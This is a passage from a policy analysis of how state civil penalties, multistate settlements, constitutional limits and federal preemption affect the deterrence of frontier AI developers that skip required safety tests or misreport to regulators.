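These numbers don't measure the probability that a violation is punished. The database leaves out informal investigations and includes only cases that ended in a settlement or similar resolution, so it omits joint inquiries that ended with no action. Even if every settlement in a database involved a payment, many violations could still have gone unpunished.

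Margaret Lemos has argued that attorneys general face conflicts of interest when they seek money on consumers' behalf, and she and Max Minzner suspect that the prospect of money leads enforcers to neglect other remedies. Cox and colleagues found less reason for concern, since states obtained limits on a defendant's future conduct in every group case and in about 96% of the cases they resolved alone, excluding defaults. Those figures don't show whether the limits were strict enough, or whether the states gave up tougher terms for more money.

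The same study shows that defendants may pay less than the announced penalty. States acting alone suspended some or all of the civil penalty in 44% of the cases that had one, so the defendant did not have to pay the full amount unless it broke the agreement. Suspension was more common for small awards, and none of the large-group settlements used it, so a frontier developer would probably have to pay the full amount it agreed to.

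Party politics may also matter less than national disputes over AI suggest. In a later study, Widman found that states' overall consumer enforcement strategies did not closely follow party lines. But a state that would join a bipartisan privacy case might still refuse to join an AI safety case if its leaders opposed regulating AI.

### Consumer-protection laws reach further than frontier AI laws

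Every state has had a general consumer-protection law since 1981, so dozens of states could form a coalition under those laws, compared with at most three under the existing frontier AI laws.

The general laws prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices without listing every forbidden act, so attorneys general can apply them to new products without new legislation. *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman, 2021) treats multistate data-protection settlements as a form of national policymaking where Congress has not passed a comprehensive law. AI settlements could play a similar role by requiring a developer to change its practices nationwide.

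States have begun using existing laws against AI companies. In *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*, the lawyers Frankel, Chandler and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 Texas investigation into misleading claims about a healthcare AI product. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sought an injunction against a company whose chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The lawyers also discuss a letter about child safety from 44 attorneys general to major AI companies, and they expect more joint enforcement. Their June 2026 review doesn't mention a multistate settlement with an AI company, so the letter is better evidence that states can organize than that they will collect penalties.

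These cases concern what companies or their products told the public. A law about consumer transactions would be harder to use against a developer that secretly failed to test a model for weapons risks. The table gives a rough comparison, but the outcome would depend on each state's law and the facts.

| Violation | Frontier AI laws | General consumer-protection laws |
|---|---|---|
| False public statement about a model's risks | California, New York and Illinois | Potentially every state, if it deceived consumers |
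| Breaking a published safety framework | California, New York and, from 2028, Illinois | Arguable, especially if customers relied on the promise |
| Failing to report a safety incident to the state | California, New York and Illinois | Difficult without deception or harm to consumers |
| Failing to get a required audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Difficult, unless the developer claimed to have had one |

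A state without a frontier AI law can thus add to the cost of some violations but not others. A large coalition of states might form if a developer told customers it had completed a safety test when it hadn't, but states with frontier AI laws might have to act alone if it failed to report an incident and said nothing to the public. A legislature therefore has more reason to rely on other states to penalize false public statements than to penalize missing reports.

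For violations that do deceive consumers, the possible settlement could matter much more than the frontier AI penalties. A developer that saw a 3% chance of paying $391.5 million, as Google did, would expect to lose about $12 million, enough to deter it from skipping a test that costs $10 million. But Google has far more users than most AI companies, and the states accused it of misleading users for years, so a developer wouldn't necessarily expect such a large settlement over one skipped test.

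A state that joins a coalition could also lose its frontier AI penalty. Suppose California and 39 other states accuse a developer of lying about a model's risks. California has an additional claim under SB 53, but the developer will probably want the settlement to release every claim based on the alleged lie. California would then receive one share of the total, with no guarantee of an extra $1 million for its SB 53 claim.

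California could ask for a larger share, or insist on keeping the SB 53 claim and suing separately. Either demand would be more persuasive if the state could win much more than $1 million in court. A higher penalty can therefore be useful even when California expects to settle, because it gives the attorney general a better alternative to accepting the group's offer. How much the higher penalty raises the final total depends on whether the developer believes California would refuse to sign.

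## Legal limits on punishing for other states and on adding penalties up

A higher maximum penalty gives a state more bargaining power and lets it deter violations without help from other states. The US Constitution limits how large a penalty a state can impose and which harms it may count in setting it. The leading cases involve repainted cars, undeclared cash and pork, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Separate rules govern what happens when several states punish the same conduct, and they mostly leave the outcome to the enforcers.

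### Alabama's attempt to punish for the whole country

In 1990 Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, bought a new BMW for about $40,750 and later learned that the company had repainted it before the sale. BMW had a nationwide policy of not telling dealers about repairs that cost less than 3% of a car's price. A jury put Gore's loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages. Gore had asked for that sum, which he calculated by multiplying $4,000 by the roughly 1,000 such cars BMW had sold across the country.

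Only 14 of those cars were sold in Alabama. The state's highest court cut the award to $2 million, but in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even this was "grossly excessive". It noted that the jury's method would have produced $56,000 if applied only to the 14 Alabama cars.

Gore had defended the award by arguing that BMW had one national policy, and that a penalty based only on its Alabama sales would give it no reason to change that policy. This is in effect the argument for a stand-alone penalty. The Court replied that Alabama could insist on its own disclosure rule within Alabama, but could not punish conduct that was lawful where it occurred and had no impact on Alabama or its residents, or use penalties to change lawful conduct in other states. About 60% of the repainted cars had gone to states where not disclosing the repair was not an unfair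 trade practice.

The Court left open whether a state may punish conduct in another state that was also illegal there. It mostly answered that question in State Farm v. Campbell (2003), which Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process* abridges. A Utah jury had awarded $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that mishandled a claim, after hearing evidence about the insurer's conduct in other states. The Court reversed the award and said that a state generally has no legitimate concern in punishing acts outside its borders, even unlawful ones.

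These cases probably don't stop New York from penalizing a developer that skips a test in San Francisco. The skipped test affects New Yorkers if they use the model, and New York's own law requires the developer to follow the safety framework. It is less clear how large a penalty the cases allow.

### Which harms and gains a state may count

According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a state must justify any economic penalty, including "legislatively authorized fines", by its interest in protecting its own consumers and economy. This seriously limits penalties based on harm. In the running example, a state whose residents bear a tenth of the harm could justify a penalty of only $4 million. A purely self-interested state would choose that amount anyway, and it is too small to deter the developer by itself.

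A penalty based on the developer's gain is easier to defend. The developer saves $10 million by skipping the test, and none of that saving can be assigned to a particular state, because testing the model for Californians costs as much as testing it for everyone. Gore made a similar claim about BMW's national policy, but the Court found no evidence in the record that BMW couldn't comply in Alabama alone. A state would have a stronger factual case than Gore did, because a car company can disclose repairs in only one state, but a developer can't run a weapons-risk test that protects only Illinois.

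A court might still object that the penalty forces a developer to run a test that 47 states don't require. A legislature would therefore be wise to justify a high penalty as the minimum needed to protect its own residents. If the official record includes a statement that the penalty is high because other states have failed to act, the developer's lawyers will use it to challenge the penalty.

### Why the limits on juries may not bind a legislature

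Gore also set out three guideposts for deciding whether punitive damages are excessive: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar conduct. In State Farm the Court added that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional.

That ratio would rule out many stand-alone penalties. If a company should pay H/p in total and has already paid H in compensation, it owes H/p − H in punitive damages, which is 1/p − 1 times the compensation. A limit of nine to one allows full deterrence only when the probability of punishment is at least 10%. The limit is even more restrictive for a state acting on behalf of the whole country. In the running example, the right total is $40 million, so a company that had paid $2 million to local victims would owe $38 million in punitive damages,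 or 19 times the compensation.

Weil's proposal to use punitive damages against catastrophic AI risk has the same difficulty. In the earlier example, courts would add $500 million to $50 million in compensation, a ratio of ten to one. The second guidepost lets a court consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff.

The limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages probably does not apply to a penalty set by statute. The Court's main concern was fair notice, and a company can learn in advance from a statutory maximum how much it could owe. In State Farm the Court also worried about juries that receive vague instructions, whereas a legislature debates its figures in public. Under the third guidepost, courts use civil penalties as a standard for judging jury awards, which would make little sense if those penalties were equally suspect. And a penalty for skipping a test may have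 no compensatory damages to compare it with.

Older law supports the same conclusion. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 statutory penalty against a railroad that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, over 100 times the loss. The Court asked only whether the penalty was "wholly disproportioned to the offense". In 2012 a federal appeals court applied that test instead of the Gore test and approved $222,000 in statutory damages against a woman who had shared 24 songs online. Both payments went to private parties, so neither case settles the rule for penalties paid to a state.

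The limit on punishing for other states is harder to avoid, since the Court expressly applied it to fines in Gore. Because Gore was about a jury award, a later court could treat the remark about fines as unnecessary to the decision, but a legislature shouldn't count on that.

### When a fine is excessive

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, including penalties paid to a government as punishment. The Supreme Court first struck down a penalty as excessive under this clause in United States v. Bajakajian (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the federal government wanted to keep all of it. The money was lawfully his, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The Court held that taking the full amount would be "grossly disproportional" to the offense. The Court held in Timbs v. Indiana (2019) that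 the clause also binds the states, in a case about a $42,000 Land Rover seized from a man convicted of a drug offense.

Bajakajian's offense, like many violations of the AI laws, was a failure to report. The Court thought it had done little harm because the government had lost only information. A developer that files a routine risk summary late could make the same argument. That argument is much weaker for a developer that hides a loss of control over its model, since officials might have used a report of it to protect people.

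Large companies can raise this defense too. In *P. ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds*, a tobacco company challenged a $14,826,200 fine for giving away cigarettes at a street fair and other events, and the California Supreme Court called the constitutional question "close and difficult". California courts now weigh four factors: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay.

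In a case against a frontier developer, the last factor favors the state, but the third favors the developer because low penalties in some states can make a high penalty in another harder to defend. A state that imposed a $50 million penalty would have to defend it against maximums of $1 million and $3 million for nearly identical violations elsewhere. Courts do give legislatures a lot of room, and evidence of the developer's gain would help the state. A $48 million penalty for a violation that earned $24 million is only twice the gain, which is much easier to justify than a penalty based on a catastrophe that never happened.

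### The argument that state AI laws burden interstate commerce

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that the clause also restricts the states even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, quotes the Supreme Court's description of this restriction as a "negative command". A law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike can still fail the Pike test, named after a 1970 case, if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

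The Court made that test harder to use in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). It upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, even though nearly all the pork Californians ate came from farms outside the state.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI laws are more vulnerable than California's pork law. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. They note that pork producers could follow California's rule everywhere, set aside some of their pigs for California, or stop selling there. A developer lacks the last two options, because a safety document about a model describes the same model everywhere, and a developer who publishes an open model cannot keep it out of New York. Many AI products are also free, so there is no price to raise when costs go up.

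Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that a model trained under one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's, whereas a pig is the same animal whichever state's rules the farmer follows (Frazier 2025, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*). No company can afford 50 training runs, he argued, so one state's requirements would shape the product that everybody gets.

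The votes in Ross also give the industry some hope. Five of the nine justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted to uphold the law because she thought judges couldn't weigh a moral objection to cruelty against dollars. AI laws aim to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts routinely weigh against costs. Perault and Ramaswamy contend that the weighing would go against the states because the laws require procedures and documents with no proven effect on safety. They also note that in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the price of insulin sold outside the state.

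This kind of weighing could lead a court to strike down a sensible rule. In the running example, the $10 million safety test is worth running because it prevents $20 million in expected harm nationwide. But if a court counted only the $2 million prevented in one state, the burden would be five times the benefit.

In reply, the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that differences among state laws are expected under the Constitution. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court held that large effects on a national market are not enough to invalidate a law, and challengers need evidence that compliance is infeasible or that the burden is clearly excessive. Courts were more suspicious of state internet laws around 2000, when websites couldn't tell where their visitors were. Companies can now detect a user's location and switch features on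 or off by state, and AI companies already adapt their products to different countries' privacy laws.

This answers the objection about products better than the one about tests, because a developer can disable a feature in Illinois but can't confine a test of the underlying model there. The states' better answer is that none of the three laws specifies how a developer must train a model. Each developer writes its own framework, and because the laws are so similar, one framework and one set of tests can probably satisfy all three.

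Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in September 2025 about an earlier version of New York's bill, which based its threshold on training costs and could have blocked the release of a model. They worried most about startups, but the enacted laws can't fine a company with less than $500 million in revenue.

I think a challenge to the current laws on this ground would probably fail. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of state regulation, complains in *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) that Ross marks a "significant retreat" from policing state laws with effects elsewhere. The doctrine is still unpredictable, though, and scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution limits a state's reach beyond its borders, as The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* explains. The US Justice Department created a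 task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, so courts may have to decide.

The size of the penalty should matter little to this argument because the burden on commerce comes from the duty itself. The exception is a duty so vague that developers change their products to stay well clear of a violation.

### Why several states may punish the same act

The Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offense, but the Supreme Court treats each state as a separate sovereign that can enforce its own laws against the same act. In Heath v. Alabama (1985), a man hired two others to kidnap and kill his wife. They took her from Alabama, and police found her body in Georgia. He pleaded guilty in Georgia to avoid a death sentence, and Alabama then tried him for the same killing and sentenced him to death. The Court allowed the second prosecution. It reaffirmed the principle in Gamble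 v. United States (2019), which involved state and federal prosecutions. Since two states can each impose a criminal sentence for the same killing, they can surely each collect a civil penalty when a developer skips a required test.

Volkswagen installed software that cheated emissions tests, and it settled the federal government's claims for more than $20 billion. The settlement did not release state and local claims, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Volkswagen Litigation* (2020), and two counties in Florida and Utah sued for their own penalties. Fox Business' *U.S. court refuses to shield Volkswagen in diesel lawsuits* reports that the counties sought $5,000 a day for tampering. The appeals court held that federal law blocked the counties' claims about new cars but not those about software changes made after sale, and it acknowledged that the result might be "staggering liability".

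In June 2023 a district judge dismissed all the counties' remaining claims, according to *S&C Obtains Summary Judgment for Volkswagen in Emissions Litigation Brought by Counties*, an announcement by Volkswagen's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. After nearly seven years of litigation, the counties had collected no money from their right to add to the federal penalty.

The excessive-fines rule gives a company little protection against the combined total of several states' fines. A court reviewing New York's fine asks whether that fine is out of proportion to the violation of New York's law, and the Supreme Court has never required the reviewing court to count California's fine as well. If ten states each imposed a constitutional $20 million penalty, the developer would owe $200 million.

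### How enforcers hold back

Enforcers often choose not to use their full power. In May 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice adopted a policy against what critics call piling on. *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings* tells the department's lawyers to avoid unnecessary duplicate penalties when several parts of the department pursue a company for the same misconduct. They should also try, "as appropriate", to consider what the company pays to other federal, state, local and foreign authorities, but they may give those payments less weight when the misconduct was egregious or the company was slow to disclose it.

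The federal policy on coordinating penalties binds only federal lawyers, so a state attorney general can ignore it. It also limits the credit a company can get for paying a state. Galeotti (2025), in *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties in Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory*, told federal criminal prosecutors to put victims first when deciding whether to grant a credit. Federal criminal fines go into a fund for crime victims, so prosecutors generally shouldn't subtract a state penalty that would go into the state's general treasury. The company must also ask for coordination early, and it will usually have to pay the other authority within a year of the federal settlement. If a developer's lie about a model's risks led to both a federal fraud case and a state penalty, the developer might well have to pay both in full.

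Credits for penalties paid to another country are more common in foreign-bribery cases, where two countries often pursue the same company. The French bank Société Générale paid a broker over $90 million, some of which went to Libyan officials, and earned about $523 million from the resulting investments. In 2018 it agreed to a criminal penalty of $585 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Société Générale S.A. Agrees to Pay $860 Million in Criminal Penalties*. The United States credited the $292,776,444 that the bank would pay to France, half the total, toward that penalty.

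| | With the credit | If the penalties had added up |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the United States | $293 million | $585 million |
| Paid to France | $293 million | $293 million |
| Total | $585 million | $878 million |
| Probability of punishment needed to cancel the $523 million profit | 89% | 60% |

France's penalty moved money from the American treasury to the French one and cost the bank nothing extra. With penalties totaling $585 million, the bribery would have been unprofitable only if the bank had put its chance of being caught and punished at 89% or more. France may still have increased deterrence, since its prosecutors helped the American investigation, and such help makes punishment more likely.

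The practice continued in December 2024, when McKinsey's African subsidiary agreed to pay $122.85 million over bribes in South Africa and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed to credit up to half of that amount for payments to South African authorities. Fewer new cases have followed, and Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026) describes foreign-bribery enforcement in early 2026 as relatively slow.

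### The European rule against punishing twice

European Union law requires some restraint. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offense, and the EU's Court of Justice applies this rule to large fines on companies. The court explained the rule in two judgments in March 2022.

The first case concerned bpost, Belgium's postal company. The postal regulator had fined it €2.3 million over a system of discounts, and the competition authority then fined it €37.4 million for much the same conduct, after taking the earlier fine into account. The Court held that the test is whether the facts are the same, even if the two authorities enforce different laws. A second penalty is still allowed if clear rules make it foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty matches the seriousness of the offense.

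The second judgment concerned Nordzucker, a German sugar producer. Germany's competition authority had already acted against a sugar cartel when Austria's authority brought its own case, which relied partly on a phone call about the Austrian market. The Court held that Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not already covered the cartel's effects in Austria. Austria could not justify punishing the same effects again by claiming a different purpose, because both countries were enforcing the same competition rules.

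Neither judgment binds an American state, but together they suggest a workable way to divide a penalty. Each state would penalize only the harm to its own residents, as Gore appears to require. No two penalties would then cover the same harm, so adding them up would be fair, but the total would fall short of the full harm unless every affected state acted.

### What a credit does to a shared penalty

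With full credit, the developer pays only the largest penalty that any state imposes. The table uses the earlier example of the test that saves a developer $10 million, with a 0.5 probability of punishment in each state. The last two columns depend on whether the states act independently or all act together.

| States and penalties | Expected total if penalties add up | Full credit, independent states | Full credit, states act together |
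|---|---|---|---|
| One state, $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Two states, $10 million each | $10 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| Ten states, $2 million each | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Ten states, $20 million each | $100 million | $20 million | $10 million |

Under full credit, a second state that always acts together with the first adds nothing to the expected penalty. With ten states charging $2 million each, full credit removes at least 80% of the expected penalty, and the developer skips the test even though every state enforces its law as planned. A $20 million penalty deters the developer in every column, but without credits, ten such penalties add up to ten times what deterrence requires.

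A legislature can't tell from past cases whether penalties from different states will add up or whether one state will credit what a developer has paid another. Facebook's payments in Illinois and Texas added up, while the single sum in a multistate settlement can work much like a credit. Because New York's law sets a maximum penalty and no minimum, a judge there could reduce a developer's penalty to reflect what it had paid California, or impose the full amount.

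## Whether other governments will add their penalties

Another state's fine raises what a developer expects to pay only if that state's legislature enacts it, Congress leaves it in force, and an attorney general is able and willing to sue. Even then, courts and enforcers decide whether penalties from several states add up.

### How many states have acted

In March 2026, IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed active bills on frontier or other general-purpose models in nine states without a frontier law. In six of those states, the bills dealt with catastrophic risk, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) found that by July 1, when most legislatures had finished for the year, only Illinois was about to enact a full law.

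| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Full frontier AI law | California, New York, Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection only | Connecticut |
| Catastrophic-risk bill still pending | Massachusetts, Michigan |
| Catastrophic-risk bill introduced, no law by July 2026 | Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah |
| Other bill on general-purpose models, no law by July 2026 | Vermont, Virginia |

A failed bill can come back, as it did in California, which enacted SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. But most legislatures have focused on other AI problems. In the first half of 2026, they introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14, but these laws won't help a state penalize a developer for skipping a weapons-risk test. Eight of the 14 were enacted in states where Republicans control the governorship and both chambers, while Democrats control all three states with frontier AI laws.

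The size of the next state's penalty is easier to predict than whether another state will enact one. After New York cut its penalties and Illinois adopted the reduced amounts, all three enacted laws had the same $1 million maximum for a first violation. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, a group that represents startups, describes the three laws as sharing a template. A fourth state that uses the template will probably copy the fines too.

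To deter the developer in the running example, twenty states would have to charge $1 million each. Seventeen are missing.

### What Massachusetts and Michigan would add

Massachusetts is the closest to becoming the fourth. Its Senate passed AI rules on July 24 as part of an economic development bill, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). According to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026), the rules would require independent evaluators to assess leading models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a model's development. Developers would also face an annual compliance review similar to the one in Illinois.

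The bill may not become law. The state House had passed its own version, without any frontier AI rules, by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the bill fails if both chambers haven't passed a final version by January 5, 2027. In early December the House's budget chief said lawmakers might not finish all twelve of the bills under negotiation, while the Senate's budget chief was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her own proposal, would also have to accept them.

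An earlier Massachusetts Senate bill, *Senate No. 2630* (2025), reproduced California's text, according to IAPP. If the final law also keeps California's penalty, the maximum will be $1 million per violation.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 is further behind. CSIS described it in mid-2026 as "not close to final approval", and the legislature's two-year session ends in late December. The bill would require outside audits and would cover some cheaper models that the enacted laws do not. It would apply to a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on its models in the previous year.

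If both states enacted a $1 million maximum, the developer's expected penalty for skipping the test would rise from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, but the developer would still save four times that amount by skipping it.

A new law also adds nothing to the penalty for a duty that it leaves out. Michigan's bill doesn't require incident reports, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2025, so passing it wouldn't raise the penalty for hiding an incident. Massachusetts would be the only state to require an evaluation every 120 days. No other state could punish a developer for refusing one, and a $1 million maximum would produce an expected penalty of $500,000. A state that creates a duty no other state imposes therefore needs a penalty that is large enough by itself, at least until other states adopt the same duty.

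### Two companies' plans for the states

OpenAI and Anthropic both lobby for state frontier AI laws, but with different aims. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a California lawyer's commentary on POLITICO's reporting, describes OpenAI as trying to get states to adopt matching laws and Anthropic as trying to get each state to go further than the last.

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". In August 2025, it asked Governor Newsom to lead in harmonizing state rules with national and global standards (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged states to pass "laws that mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Lehane named three core elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits.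 He did not include penalties, and he warned that adding much else could lead to "policy creep".

Under this plan, more states would adopt penalties of roughly the current size. The total would grow as states joined, but a state that wanted to charge $20 million would break the pattern. Matching another state's law can also lower penalties, as happened in New York. According to Tokmakov, OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to align the state's bill with California's. The amendment that aligned them also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, though that doesn't show that OpenAI asked for the cut.

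A federal law might also replace the state penalties before they add up to a large total. OpenAI sees the state laws as a step toward a federal one. Its June 2026 blueprint would codify the California, New York and Illinois laws at the federal level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress replaced twenty $1 million state penalties with one $1 million federal penalty, the developer's expected penalty would fall from $10 million to $500,000.

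OpenAI sometimes asks for stricter state law. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The changes it requested concerned monitoring and cybersecurity, not the size of the penalty.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but by July 2026 its head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, was telling POLITICO that "transparency and self-reporting" were no longer sufficient. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Fernandez praised the Massachusetts rules on X for setting a higher safety standard, and that OpenAI and Google oppose them. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that the frequent evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. Fowler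 compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart.

So far, successive state laws have increased developers' duties much more than fines. California required developers to report on themselves, Illinois added auditors, and Massachusetts may add evaluators, but no enacted law has raised the maximum fine for a first violation. Stricter checking helps because it makes violations harder to hide. If it raised the probability of punishment in all three states from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected penalty for a first violation would rise from $1.5 million to $2.7 million. A single state acting alone would benefit more, since the penalty it needs would fall from $20 million to about $11 million.

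Both companies would have to pay these fines, so a legislature shouldn't expect either of them to campaign for larger ones.

### What Congress could take away

The federal government can remove state penalties in several ways. Preemption replaces state law with federal law, while a moratorium suspends the states' authority for a time without necessarily replacing it (Center for American Progress, 2025). Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium in mid-2025. Republican lawmakers tried again that November with language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

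In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI. A president can't repeal state laws this way, so the order puts pressure on the states instead. It set up the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

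The order may have discouraged some legislatures. Babwah Brennen counted 29 states that had enacted any AI law by July 1, 2026, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. But the states that had not enacted one followed no clear pattern. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control, and differences in broadband funding explained little. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois followed in July.

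Congress has since moved toward replacing the state laws with federal duties.

| Proposal | What would happen to state law | What developers would face |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Three-year preemption of state laws on developing AI models | Federal safety duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per day |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Uniform national standards to avoid a state patchwork | Published frameworks, incident reports and audits by licensed verifiers |
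| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law would override state AI laws | A duty of care, and federal power to block a release |

The first proposal could make penalties heavier. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one sponsor's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new standards. A developer that went 20 days without running a required test could owe $20 million, which would be enough to deter it in the running example.

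A daily penalty works less well against a developer that is only trying to release sooner. If it releases a model a week early and finishes the test seven days later, it would owe at most $7 million, with an expected penalty of $3.5 million. By the earlier estimate, releasing a week early could be worth $24 million to Anthropic if a new model accounted for a quarter of its October growth.

The same two representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later led the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors say it would set uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports. Access to these reports would make violations easier to find, but wouldn't by itself give the attorneys general power to collect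 penalties.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had published no text of their Senate proposal by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government would have, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking a release could deter a developer far more than a fine, since the developer would lose the sales it had hoped to gain by skipping the test.

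Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Lehane expects a national law in early 2027. The pending federal bills expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Even before the election, a legal foundation's commentary (WLF, 2026) argued that preempting state laws would require a bipartisan compromise. A moratorium on state laws without federal duties to replace them now looks unlikely, but a deal that replaces state laws with stronger federal duties remains plausible.

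A legislature choosing a penalty should think mainly about the case in which its own law survives federal preemption. If Congress displaces every state's law, it removes a $20 million penalty as well as a $1 million one, so the amount makes no difference. Selective federal lawsuits are an exception, because they could remove one state's penalty and leave the others in place, and the task force might first sue a state with an unusually high penalty.

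Suppose a fourth state expects its own law to survive along with the other three, and trusts all three states to enforce theirs. Those three states contribute $1.5 million to the expected penalty for a first violation, so the fourth has to supply the remaining $8.5 million. With a 0.5 probability of punishment, it needs a $17 million penalty, only 15% less than the $20 million it would need if it ignored the others.

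### When a developer can follow federal rules instead

The three state laws allow for future federal rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency can designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. In California and New York this option covers only reports of critical safety incidents, but in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and audits.

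These clauses change which rule the developer must follow but leave the state penalty in place. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it has violated state law. If all three states designated the same federal reporting rule and a developer missed its deadline, each state could still seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Any federal penalty could be added to those amounts, unless the federal law said otherwise.

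A common standard might even make it easier for state penalties to accumulate. Today a developer could report an incident after ten days, which would meet California's usual 15-day deadline but break the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois. Under one designated rule, a late report would be late in all three states. The drawback for a legislature is that a federal agency would define the duty and might see the evidence first.

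The clauses also weaken the argument that a later federal law preempts state laws without saying so, since developers could comply with both. They do not protect state laws that Congress expressly preempts.

### Whether attorneys general will sue

A state can enact a penalty and never collect it. The 0.5 probability of punishment in the running example could come from an 80% chance that the state discovers a violation, a 70% chance that the attorney general pursues it, and a 90% chance that a court agrees. If a lack of staff halved the chance that the attorney general pursues a violation, the probability of punishment would fall to 0.25, and the three states' expected penalties for a first violation would fall from $1.5 million to about $750,000.

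Frontier AI cases could strain even a large office. Its lawyers may need specialists to explain what a promised test involved and whether the developer ran it, and many of the people who know the most about the subject work for the developer. OpenAI's Lehane argues that states shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the concern is reasonable when someone has to judge how dangerous a model is. It is weaker when someone has to check whether a company published a report on time or ran a test it had promised.

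Outside checks can reduce the cost to the state, because the findings of auditors in Illinois or evaluators in Massachusetts would give an attorney general a starting point for an investigation. But the office that receives information may not be the one that sues. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general brings the lawsuits, so the two offices have to cooperate.

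An attorney general with enough staff may still decide against a case. The penalty is small, the developer may be an important employer, and a lawsuit could provoke a fight with the federal government. States that had enacted AI laws by July 2026 averaged $742.2 million in federal broadband funding, by Babwah Brennen's count. Even a small risk to that money could outweigh a $1 million penalty. But an attorney general might welcome a fight with a large technology company, especially after a publicized incident.

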